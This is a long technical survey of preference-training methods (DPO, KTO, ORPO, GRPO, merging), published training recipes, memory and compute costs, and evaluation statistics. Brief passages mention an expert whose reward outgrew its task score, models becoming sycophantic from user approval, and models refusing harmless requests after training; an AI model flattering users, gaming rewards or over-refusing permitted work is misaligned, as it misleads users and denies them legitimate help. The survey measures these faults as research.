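ORPO tends to behave like SFT. It scored within a point of SFT on Li's maths test, and its safety transferred about as poorly as SFT's in both experiments on harmful requests. This would explain why its ranking varies so much. ORPO does well when imitating the chosen answers is enough, and badly when the model has to learn what to avoid in situations those answers don't cover.

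The experiments conflict most over KTO and DPO. Model size can't explain the conflict, because KTO both beat and lost to DPO at around 7 billion parameters. A biased judge can't fully explain it either, since some of KTO's largest wins came on maths problems with exact answers. The training data is a more plausible explanation. The two experiments most favourable to KTO, one in the KTO paper and one by Saeidi and colleagues, both trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, so they are closer to one repeated result than to two independent ones. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, with Llama models and much more tuning, and found that DPO beat APO-Zero, a loss very close to KTO. Weakly tuned DPO runs are therefore a likely reason for KTO's early lead. The evidence for KTO is more consistent when developers skip SFT.

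### What the comparisons leave out

None of these experiments includes merging, so a developer can't tell from them whether interpolating a DPO model with its SFT starting point would help more than switching to KTO. Testing this would take little compute because the merged models need no training.

These experiments also don't compare human and AI labels across the different losses. Karouzos and colleagues came closest with their teacher-made data, but it changed the responses as well as the labels. A direct test would have people and an AI labeler judge the same pairs, then train DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO on each set of labels. This would produce eight models, and merging each with its starting model would add eight more.

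KTO also lacks a fair test of its main purpose, which is learning from feedback that never came in pairs. The large comparisons gave it preference pairs split into good and bad examples, and DPO could use the same pairs intact. When feedback is unpaired, the realistic alternative to KTO is to discard the bad examples and run SFT on the good ones.

Finally, the models are small. The largest in the table has 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested has 14 billion. A few earlier experiments used models of 27 to 34 billion parameters, but they compared DPO with either KTO or PPO and left out ORPO. Li's rankings changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a result at 8 billion is weak evidence about a model many times larger.

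## How published training recipes combine the methods

Developers' technical reports describe whole pipelines and cover far larger models than the direct comparisons did, but developers rarely train a model twice to measure what one step contributed. A published recipe therefore shows that a method is workable at a certain scale and alongside certain other stages, but not that it beats the alternatives. A team may choose a method because its software already supports it or because its last model used it. Most of the detail comes from open-weight developers, because closed ones disclose little.

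Reinforcement learning has the largest role in the newest reports, with programs and AI judges supplying the rewards. DPO has become a smaller step, and KTO and ORPO hardly appear.

### From rounds of DPO to separate experts

Meta's 2024 recipe for its open-weight Llama 3 models had six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared responses, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses for SFT, then ran DPO on the comparisons. It also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used GPT-4o to label its preference pairs and, after SFT and DPO, added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. For Gemma 3, in 2025, Google combined distillation with reinforcement learning that used versions of WARM and WARP,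 and did not use DPO.

Several developers in 2026 train separate experts and then combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training an expert for each domain, such as maths, coding or instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO, with reward models made for its domain. A single model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation. This model writes a response, the expert assigns a probability to each token, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities. RLHF's penalty uses the same calculation, but with the reference model in place of the expert.

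According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model.

### Merging experts in a 375-billion-parameter model

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team chose to build it by merging five expert models rather than by distillation. The experts all started from the same checkpoint and specialize in web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. Each was trained with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

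They had practical reasons for this. When one model trains on every domain at once, it may improve quickly in some but do worse in others as a result. Separate teams can instead train an expert for each domain, using different computers and settings that suit the domain. Merging the experts takes only a few minutes.

For most weights, the recipe averages each change over only the experts that made it. If one expert out of five raises a weight by 0.4 and the rest leave it alone, the merged weight rises by the full 0.4, whereas a plain average would raise it by 0.08. For the parts of the network that process every token, where all the experts' changes overlap, the recipe uses a more elaborate method that accounts for changes the experts share.

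| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Matching expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Customer service with tools (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Avoiding false answers (Omniscience) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
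| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

The merged model beat the matching expert on four of the six tests that had one, and kept about two-thirds of the gain on banking. It also improved on command-line tasks, for which there was no expert. This is good evidence that merging can work at a scale far beyond the earlier experiments. But the comparison doesn't include a plain average, a distilled model or a model trained on all the domains together, so it is unclear from these results whether the elaborate merge was necessary.

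The merged model then went through SFT on 330 billion tokens to address remaining weaknesses, such as handling unfamiliar tool-use formats. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of the demonstrations. This reversed the classic order, in which SFT comes before reinforcement learning. The developers used neither reinforcement learning nor merging for the 32- and 36-billion-parameter models. For the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, they combined experts in both ways, first merging two by task arithmetic and then distilling from several teachers.

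### Programs and AI judges as the source of reward

Much of the reward in *K2-Horizon* came from language models. For office work, a judge model gave the finished files a graded score based on the task's criteria, which is direct RLAIF with a rubric. For web search, a judge model only checked whether the answer matched a known correct one, so its preferences had less influence. Programs checked requirements such as length and keywords.

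The instruction-following expert also learned when to say that it didn't know. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining to answer 0.25. On a question it should decline, it earned a reward only for declining. If the model can tell that a question is answerable, guessing earns more on average than declining only when its chance of being right is above 25%.

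An expert's reward can rise by more than its task performance. During training, the office-work expert's reward rose by 21 points, from 58.9 to 80.2, while its task score rose by 11, from 69.3 to 80.3. The rest of the increase in reward came from avoiding penalties for faulty tool calls.

For tasks that a program can't easily check, DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that evaluates responses. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that this reduces but doesn't remove the need for large-scale human annotation.

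Anthropic has published a little about how it uses AI feedback in its closed models. When it released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings continue the idea of the 2022 Constitutional AI method, while the other data also teaches the model what the constitution says. The announcement doesn't give the share of preference labels that still come from people, the loss, or the effect of leaving the constitution out. Similarly, when OpenAI explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it didn't say how much weight the user ratings had.

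### What remains for DPO

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works well in recipes that learn from many different teacher models, such as Olmo 3's, but that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He cites Liquid AI's LFM2 as a recipe that still uses DPO. LFM2's training used length-normalised DPO, which averages each response's implicit reward over its tokens, before a final stage of RLVR.

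Preference pairs can also repair a specific fault. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models in *K2-Horizon* tended to get stuck repeating themselves in long responses. The developers made preference pairs from examples of this in the models' own output, then ran a short final training stage with a loss called final token preference optimisation. This stage almost eliminated the runaway responses and left standard benchmark scores about the same. The largest gains were on agent tasks, where one endless response can stall the whole attempt.

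### Learning from two weak answers

Recent open recipes often use preference pairs that no person or AI judge has compared. A larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller one writes the rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model's response is better. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that training on two weak answers can improve a stronger model as long as one is reliably better than the other.

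Their simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings per response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model copied them. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1. DPO trained the model to write more or fewer headings, depending on the labels, but the data didn't specify how many to write.

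A realistic test used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and replaced its original preference data. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
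| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs matched training on the original data, which had used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. Relabeling the weak pairs with GPT-4o didn't help, giving a score of 62.9. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, as the original labeling had assumed.

The Qwen model is "weak" on average, but not at every skill. It scored 63.1 on MATH against Tülu's 31.2, so some of the improvement there may come from learning from a model that is better at math. The GSM8K result for the Llama pairs is easier to interpret because Llama 3B and Tülu had similar scores, 75.7% and 76.0%. DPO raised Tülu to 81.5%, while SFT on the same Llama responses lowered it to 70.3%, according to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*.

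A bigger gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses helped, but gains levelled off once the chosen ones averaged about 0.55 points more on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5. Two of the 21 combinations of Qwen models made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from either the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in those pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers, which would be an especially harmful case of likelihood displacement.

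They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where each model is a direction and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. In an invented two-dimensional example, the true direction is (1, 0) and the student's is (0.8, 0.6), so the student is right 80% of the time. The better of two teachers, at (0.5, 0.87), is right 67% of the time, and the worse, at (0.2, 0.98), is right 56% of the time. Adding the better teacher's direction to the student's lowers the student's accuracy to 73%. Adding the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, (0.3, −0.11), instead raises it to 87%, because the teachers' errors are similar and mostly cancel in the subtraction.

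The method fails if the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own mistakes. With the worse teacher at (0.2, −0.98), for example, the student would fall to 63%. Geng and colleagues show that this is rare in high-dimensional spaces, where the teachers' errors are usually nearly at right angles to the student's. Language models trained on similar text may have more closely related errors, so the proof explains how the effect can arise but doesn't guarantee it.

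The Allen Institute for AI used the idea in Olmo 3. Geng and Lambert describe how the team mixed these pairs with judged ones. For the judged pairs, the team added weak models to the pool and used the worst response as the rejected one. The results were less clean in practice than in the paper. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Hallucination scores improved while the model seemed to hallucinate more, which Geng and Lambert trace to length bias. The team also found that the better of two SFT models could end up far behind the other after DPO, so a developer who picks the best SFT checkpoint before preference training may pick the wrong one.

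### One recipe, stage by stage

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) gives scores after every major training stage, which few developers do. The one-billion-parameter model is built for maths and scored 94% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult school competition. Its DPO pairs came from the maths part of Olmo 3's data. The scores in the table are averages across seven maths tests.

| Stage | Source of the signal | Accuracy | Response length in tokens |
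|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then averaging of five checkpoints | A 3-billion-parameter teacher | 56.3% | 36,500 |
| DPO | A larger model's answers over a smaller one's | 56.0% | 47,200 |
| First reinforcement-learning run | Program-checked answers | 64.4% | 28,700 |
| Second run | Program-checked answers | 64.2% | 25,700 |
| Two short SFT stages, each followed by averaging | Solutions from larger models and from Limite itself | 70.0% | 34,800 |
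| Third run, with a value model | Program-checked answers | 72.8% | 48,700 |

DPO raised three of the seven scores and lowered four, leaving the average almost unchanged. But it made responses about 30% longer, and the accuracy tests for the first four stages cut responses off at 61,440 tokens. The four scores that fell were on the tests with the longest responses, so the cutoff may have hidden some of the improvement from DPO. Similarly, part of the 8-point gain from the first reinforcement-learning run may have come from shorter answers that fit within the limit. The limit doubled for the table's last two rows, so the gain from SFT and averaging is also uncertain.

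Prignano and colleagues averaged checkpoints after SFT because SFT added new skills but pulled the model away from the way of answering it had learned through reinforcement learning. They don't isolate the effect of those merges. In a separate experiment before post-training, they averaged three short training runs. The average scored 80.2% on MATH-500 when prompted to reason, compared with 74.6% for the best single run. But on GSM8K without reasoning, the average scored 17 points lower than the model all three runs had started from, perhaps because the example problems in the prompt didn't suit it. Limite's post-training started from the original model, not this average.

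Merging can also help a model keep its existing abilities while it learns a new language. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes SFT in Wolof, a West African language, followed by DPO on 233,804 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, none of them in Wolof. DPO was meant to strengthen general assistant behaviour, and merging was meant to limit forgetting. The best merge after DPO gave equal weight to the original model, the SFT model and the DPO model. Because the DPO model includes the SFT changes, this merge keeps two-thirds of the SFT changes but only one-third of the DPO changes.

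### KTO and ORPO in released models

Few well-known models have a documented use of ORPO or KTO. The largest notable ORPO model is Zephyr 141B, which Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST made in April 2024 by training Mixtral 8x22B on about 7,000 preference pairs. KTO appears mainly in specialised systems such as the Bathys search agents.

Methods closely related to KTO have had more success. According to Lambert, Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 with DPO and binary classifier optimisation in a single offline stage, on data scored by a generative reward model. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used anchored preference optimisation, the family that includes APO-Zero. It then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, to recover the model's ability to handle long texts.

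Motif Technologies tried both DPO and KTO for a general-purpose model, which is unusual. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) says that DPO consistently performed better than KTO and gave more appropriate responses. After SFT on about 5 million examples, the company ran DPO twice, first on Tülu 3's AI-labelled pairs and then on a smaller set that included human votes from Chatbot Arena. It hoped to reduce overfitting by moving from broad to more carefully selected data.

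The report gives no scores or KTO settings to support the choice. Motif's experience is a reason to start with DPO when the data is already paired, as Motif's was, but it offers little guidance for unpaired feedback.

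## Choosing a method and testing the choice

The feedback a team already has usually determines which method it should try first. Computing requirements matter less than papers on new methods suggest, at least when choosing among DPO, KTO and ORPO, but PPO needs twice as much memory as any of them.

### Memory

Training every weight of a model takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser, together take 8. A frozen model takes only 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 GB for training and 16 GB when frozen.

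| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or ORPO | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO or KTO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |
| Merging two models | None | Both parents | 32 GB, no GPU needed |

The PPO row is calculated for value and reward models as large as the policy. Direct RLAIF replaces the reward model with the AI labeler, and a labeler with 70 billion parameters would add 140 GB.

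The totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores for every token. The memory they use depends on batch size and response length, and padding can waste much of it. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the open-source training library TRL pads every sequence in a batch to the length of the longest. A batch of seven 200-token responses and one 1,000-token response contains 2,400 tokens but takes up the space of 8,000.

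ORPO needs 16 GB less memory than DPO because it doesn't use a reference model. With 80 GB GPUs, both methods still need at least two. DPO can also avoid most of the extra memory use, because it needs only one fixed number from the reference model for each response, the log-probability. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes an option that computes these numbers before training and then removes the reference model from memory. For 10,000 pairs, the 20,000 stored numbers take up less than a megabyte, and DPO then needs 128 GB, the same as ORPO.

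The option doesn't work with streamed datasets or with a reference model that changes during training. It also can't be combined with Liger Kernel, an add-on that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%. A developer short of memory should try each separately, since the add-on may save more.

LoRA removes the memory difference between ORPO, DPO and KTO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all three need about 17 GB before activations. The frozen original weights take 16 GB, and training a typical adapter of about 42 million weights takes another 0.7 GB. With the adapter switched off, the original weights also serve as the reference model for DPO and KTO, provided that they already include the changes from SFT. By default, TRL loads a model at 4 bytes per parameter, which doubles the 16 GB to 32 GB.

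### Computing time and labels

ORPO needs half as many forward passes as DPO but saves less than half the computation, because both methods also run backward passes to compute gradients, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The table shows the total computation for one pair of responses, measured in forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Cost of backward passes | Total |
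|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| DPO | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| KTO, with the pair split | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

KTO needs the most computation of the three because both models also have to score a mismatched response to estimate the reference point. DPO needs a third more than ORPO. Over three passes through the data, storing the reference model's log-probabilities reduces DPO's total from 24 to 20, compared with 18 for ORPO. With a single pass, storing them saves memory but no computation. DPO also needs an SFT stage, which adds 3 per pair for each pass over the chosen responses.

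Reinforcement learning is slower mainly because the policy has to generate its responses one token at a time, whereas a model can score all the tokens of an existing response at once. In Li's experiments, GRPO also used two GPUs instead of one, so at 1.5 billion parameters it took roughly 12 times as much GPU time as SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, it took 46 times as much GPU time as the best offline methods.

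Label prices change quickly, but the token counts from the summary experiment by Lee and colleagues still give an estimate at new prices:

cost per pair = 2 × ( 830 × input price + 61 × output price )

At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, labeling a pair with a model costs 0.23 cents, or $23 for 10,000 pairs. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to $117. Human labels at $1 each would cost $10,000.

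The four cases below use invented teams. In each, "beats" means winning at least 55% of 500 direct comparisons, which is just enough to rule out chance by the usual standard.

### A product team with thumbs up and down

Suppose a team has logged 40,000 thumbs up and 10,000 thumbs down, nearly all on different prompts. The team can't build preference pairs from these, so KTO is the natural first choice. The baseline is SFT on the 40,000 approved replies. If KTO doesn't beat that baseline, the thumbs-down clicks are adding little.

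The team can start with a beta of 0.1 and 32 examples per update. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends processing at least 4 examples together, because KTO estimates the reference point poorly from fewer, even if the full batch is large. It also advises keeping the weighted ratio of good to bad examples between 1 and 4/3. If there are four good examples for every bad one and the good ones have a weight of 1, the bad ones need a weight between 3 and 4.

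Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.000005, but Hugging Face says the rate should typically not exceed 0.000001 when beta is 0.1. The team should try both, starting with the lower one. It should also shuffle the log before training, because TRL reads KTO data in a fixed order. An unshuffled log could fill a batch with one user's conversation, and the mismatched responses would then be on the same topic as the prompts.

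Two results should change the plan. If KTO fails to beat SFT, the team could generate second answers to some logged prompts, have people or an AI labeler compare them with the original answers, and switch to DPO. If KTO beats SFT but makes the model more sycophantic, the clicks are the problem, and the team should have someone relabel a sample for accuracy before training again.

Some products collect only complaints. Hugging Face reports that some users have run KTO successfully on rejected responses alone, and advises a cautious learning rate in that case.

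### A small group with 10,000 pairs and one machine

This group should start with DPO and LoRA, after SFT on the chosen responses, but it should check the pairs first. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. At that rate, 2,000 to 3,000 of the group's 10,000 pairs would be suspect. The reward model is sometimes wrong too, so the group should read a sample of these pairs before deleting any.

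The choice of dataset can determine whether DPO improves a model at all. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same training settings for every dataset. The model's average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with the best dataset, but only to 50.2 with the worst. They then built a filtered mixture that was 30% smaller than the best dataset and did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by the reward model's scores alone wasn't enough, so they also had to consider the quality of the prompts.

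The group can use a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the rate Hugging Face suggests for adapters and ten times its default for full training. If the group holds back 500 pairs for testing and uses 32 pairs per update, one pass over the rest takes 297 updates. TRL makes three passes by default, so the group should save the model after each pass and compare the saved versions. TRL also cuts off each example after 1,024 tokens, counting the prompt, which could remove the part of a long answer that made it better.

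The baseline is the SFT model trained further on the chosen responses, for as many passes as DPO made over the pairs. If DPO does worse than this baseline, better pairs will probably help more than a different loss function. If the log-probability of the chosen responses keeps falling and the answers get worse, the group can add an SFT term to the DPO loss, since TRL can combine several losses with separate weights.

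ORPO is a reasonable second choice if the group wants only one training run. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* lists a default learning rate of 0.000001, but a tutorial, *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth*, uses 0.000008 with LoRA. TRL's "beta" setting for ORPO is λ, the weight on the preference term. Its default is 0.1, though Hong and colleagues used 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. ORPO is also in TRL's experimental module, so the code may change more often.

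### A team with a written policy and no annotators

The first method to try here is DPO on AI labels. The team's model writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI labeler picks the one that follows the policy better. A beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001 are suitable starting values for full training. The team should show the labeler each pair in both orders and can drop pairs where its choice changes.

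The team still needs a few human labels. Two people responsible for the policy could each label the same 300 pairs, which takes about five hours at a minute per pair. If they agree on only 70% of pairs, the policy is probably too vague and they should rewrite it before paying for labels. If they agree on 90% but the labeler agrees with them on only 70%, the team needs a better prompt or labeler.

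With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 78% has a margin of error of 4.7 points, which is too wide to choose between similar prompts. But small differences in agreement can matter. Lee and colleagues trained one policy with their basic labeling prompt and another with a prompt that agreed with people about two points more often. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Sampling more explanations from the labeler is a poor way to raise agreement. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 explanations instead of using one, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

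The team should compare DPO with two baselines. The cheaper one is the original model with the policy in its prompt. If it does as well as DPO, training only saves the cost of a longer prompt. The other is SFT on answers that the labeling model writes with the policy in its prompt, because a strong model's answers have often been at least as useful for training as its labels. If SFT does better, the team should use it. If DPO beats both baselines but the model starts refusing harmless requests, the team should rewrite the rule that causes the refusals and relabel the data.

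### An aligned model that has got worse at maths

Suppose a model solved 75% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems after SFT and 70% after preference training. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the five-point drop is probably real, but a one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The team should next check whether the model has lost the ability or has only stopped answering in the expected format, since format greatly affected some scores in Li's tests. If the drop disappears under a scoring rule that ignores format, changing the prompt may be enough.

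If the loss is real, merging is the remedy that takes the least effort to try. The team interpolates between the SFT model and the aligned one at alphas of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, picks the merge that scores best on half of the maths problems, and reports its score on the other half. Merging is just arithmetic on two 16 GB files, so nearly all the work is in testing.

The baseline is the unmerged aligned model. A merge has to recover most of the lost maths accuracy while matching the aligned model in chat and refusing harmful requests as reliably. Safety is the most likely obstacle, since even an alpha of 0.9 made Gemma 3 12B's replies much more toxic. If maths accuracy recovers only at settings that weaken refusals, the team should stop merging and train the aligned model with GRPO on problems whose answers a program can check. It should do the same if the SFT model is just as bad at maths,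 because merging can't restore an ability that neither model has.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Before training anything, a team comparing methods should write down its tests and the result that would change its mind. Each method should get the same number of trial runs, for example 12, covering four learning rates and three values of its main setting. The ranges should suit the method, because KTO and DPO work best at different learning rates. If the best value is at the edge of a range, the range was too narrow, and the team should extend it for every method.

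The best score from a set of trial runs tends to be too high because it is partly luck. If 12 settings were equally good and their scores varied as much as those of Li's repeated DPO runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best would still score about 3.7 points above the average. The team should therefore retrain each method's best setting with new random seeds and report only the new runs.

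More seeds narrow the margin of error on the difference between two methods. With the same standard deviation of 2.3, the margins are:

| Runs per method | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |

Adding test questions doesn't help with this kind of variation. The team should also confirm that changing the seed changes the training run. In Li's runs it didn't change the data order, because the PyTorch component that orders the data used seed 0 every time. Comparing the first batches of two runs would have exposed the fault.

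Comparing three methods, with 12 trial runs and five final runs each, takes 51 runs. Li's runs cost about $3 each on average, so 51 similar runs would cost about $150. Those runs used short maths answers and mostly small models, and runs on an 8-billion-parameter model with long responses would cost far more. A team could save money by tuning on a smaller model, but the final comparison should use the model it plans to release, since rankings can change with size.

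### How many comparisons to make

A win rate from 500 comparisons has a margin of error of

1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 500 ) = 0.044

or 4.4 points either way. A result of 53% is therefore compatible with anything from a small loss to a clear win. Published tests are often no larger. The error ranges that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for their OpenAssistant experiment imply about 500 comparisons.

To tell a true win rate of 52% from 50%, a team needs

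(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With only 2,400 comparisons the margin of error would be 2 points, but the test would miss a true 52% about half the time.

An unreliable judge increases the number of comparisons needed to detect a difference between models, because random mistakes shrink the measured lead. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%.

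| True win rate | Comparisons with a perfect judge | With a judge that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 54,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 2,200 |
| 60% | 200 | 540 |

Each comparison should use a different prompt, because ten samples for each of 500 prompts give 5,000 comparisons but much less information than 5,000 prompts would. Comparing the two candidates directly also helps. If each is instead compared with the same third model on a separate set of 500 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is 6.2 points.

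### Judges, length and unfamiliar prompts

The judge should be a different model from the labeler, ideally from another company, and should evaluate each pair in both orders. People should also judge 100 or 200 of the same pairs, to estimate how often the judge is right.

A team can check for length bias by splitting the comparisons according to which response was longer. Suppose a new model won 58% of 500 comparisons and gave the longer response in 400 of them. It won 62% of those 400 and 42% of the other 100. Weighting the two groups equally gives a win rate of 52%, with a margin of error of 5.4 points, so most of the apparent lead came from length. This method can overcorrect if the longer answers were better because they had more useful detail, so the team should report both win rates.

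The test prompts should include some from outside the training domain. When Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on a dataset of code preferences, Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 57.9 to 70.7. A test limited to code would have missed the drop from 55.0 to 45.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### Refusals and sycophancy

Testing refusals requires two sets of prompts, harmful requests and harmless requests that look dangerous, with a separate score for each. Rare failures take many prompts to rule out. If a model gives no harmful replies to 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. The result applies only to requests like those in the test.

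To measure sycophancy, a team can take 400 questions that both the old and the new model answer correctly, ask them again in prompts where the user confidently suggests a wrong answer, and count how often each model agrees with it. Suppose the old model agrees on 40 questions and the new one on 64. The comparison depends on the questions where only one model agrees. If there are 36 where only the new model does and 12 where only the old one does, the difference is 24. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √48, or 7, so the new model is almost certainly more sycophantic. Factual questions won't reveal every kind of flattery, so a team that trains on user approval should also read replies to real users who ask for advice or praise.
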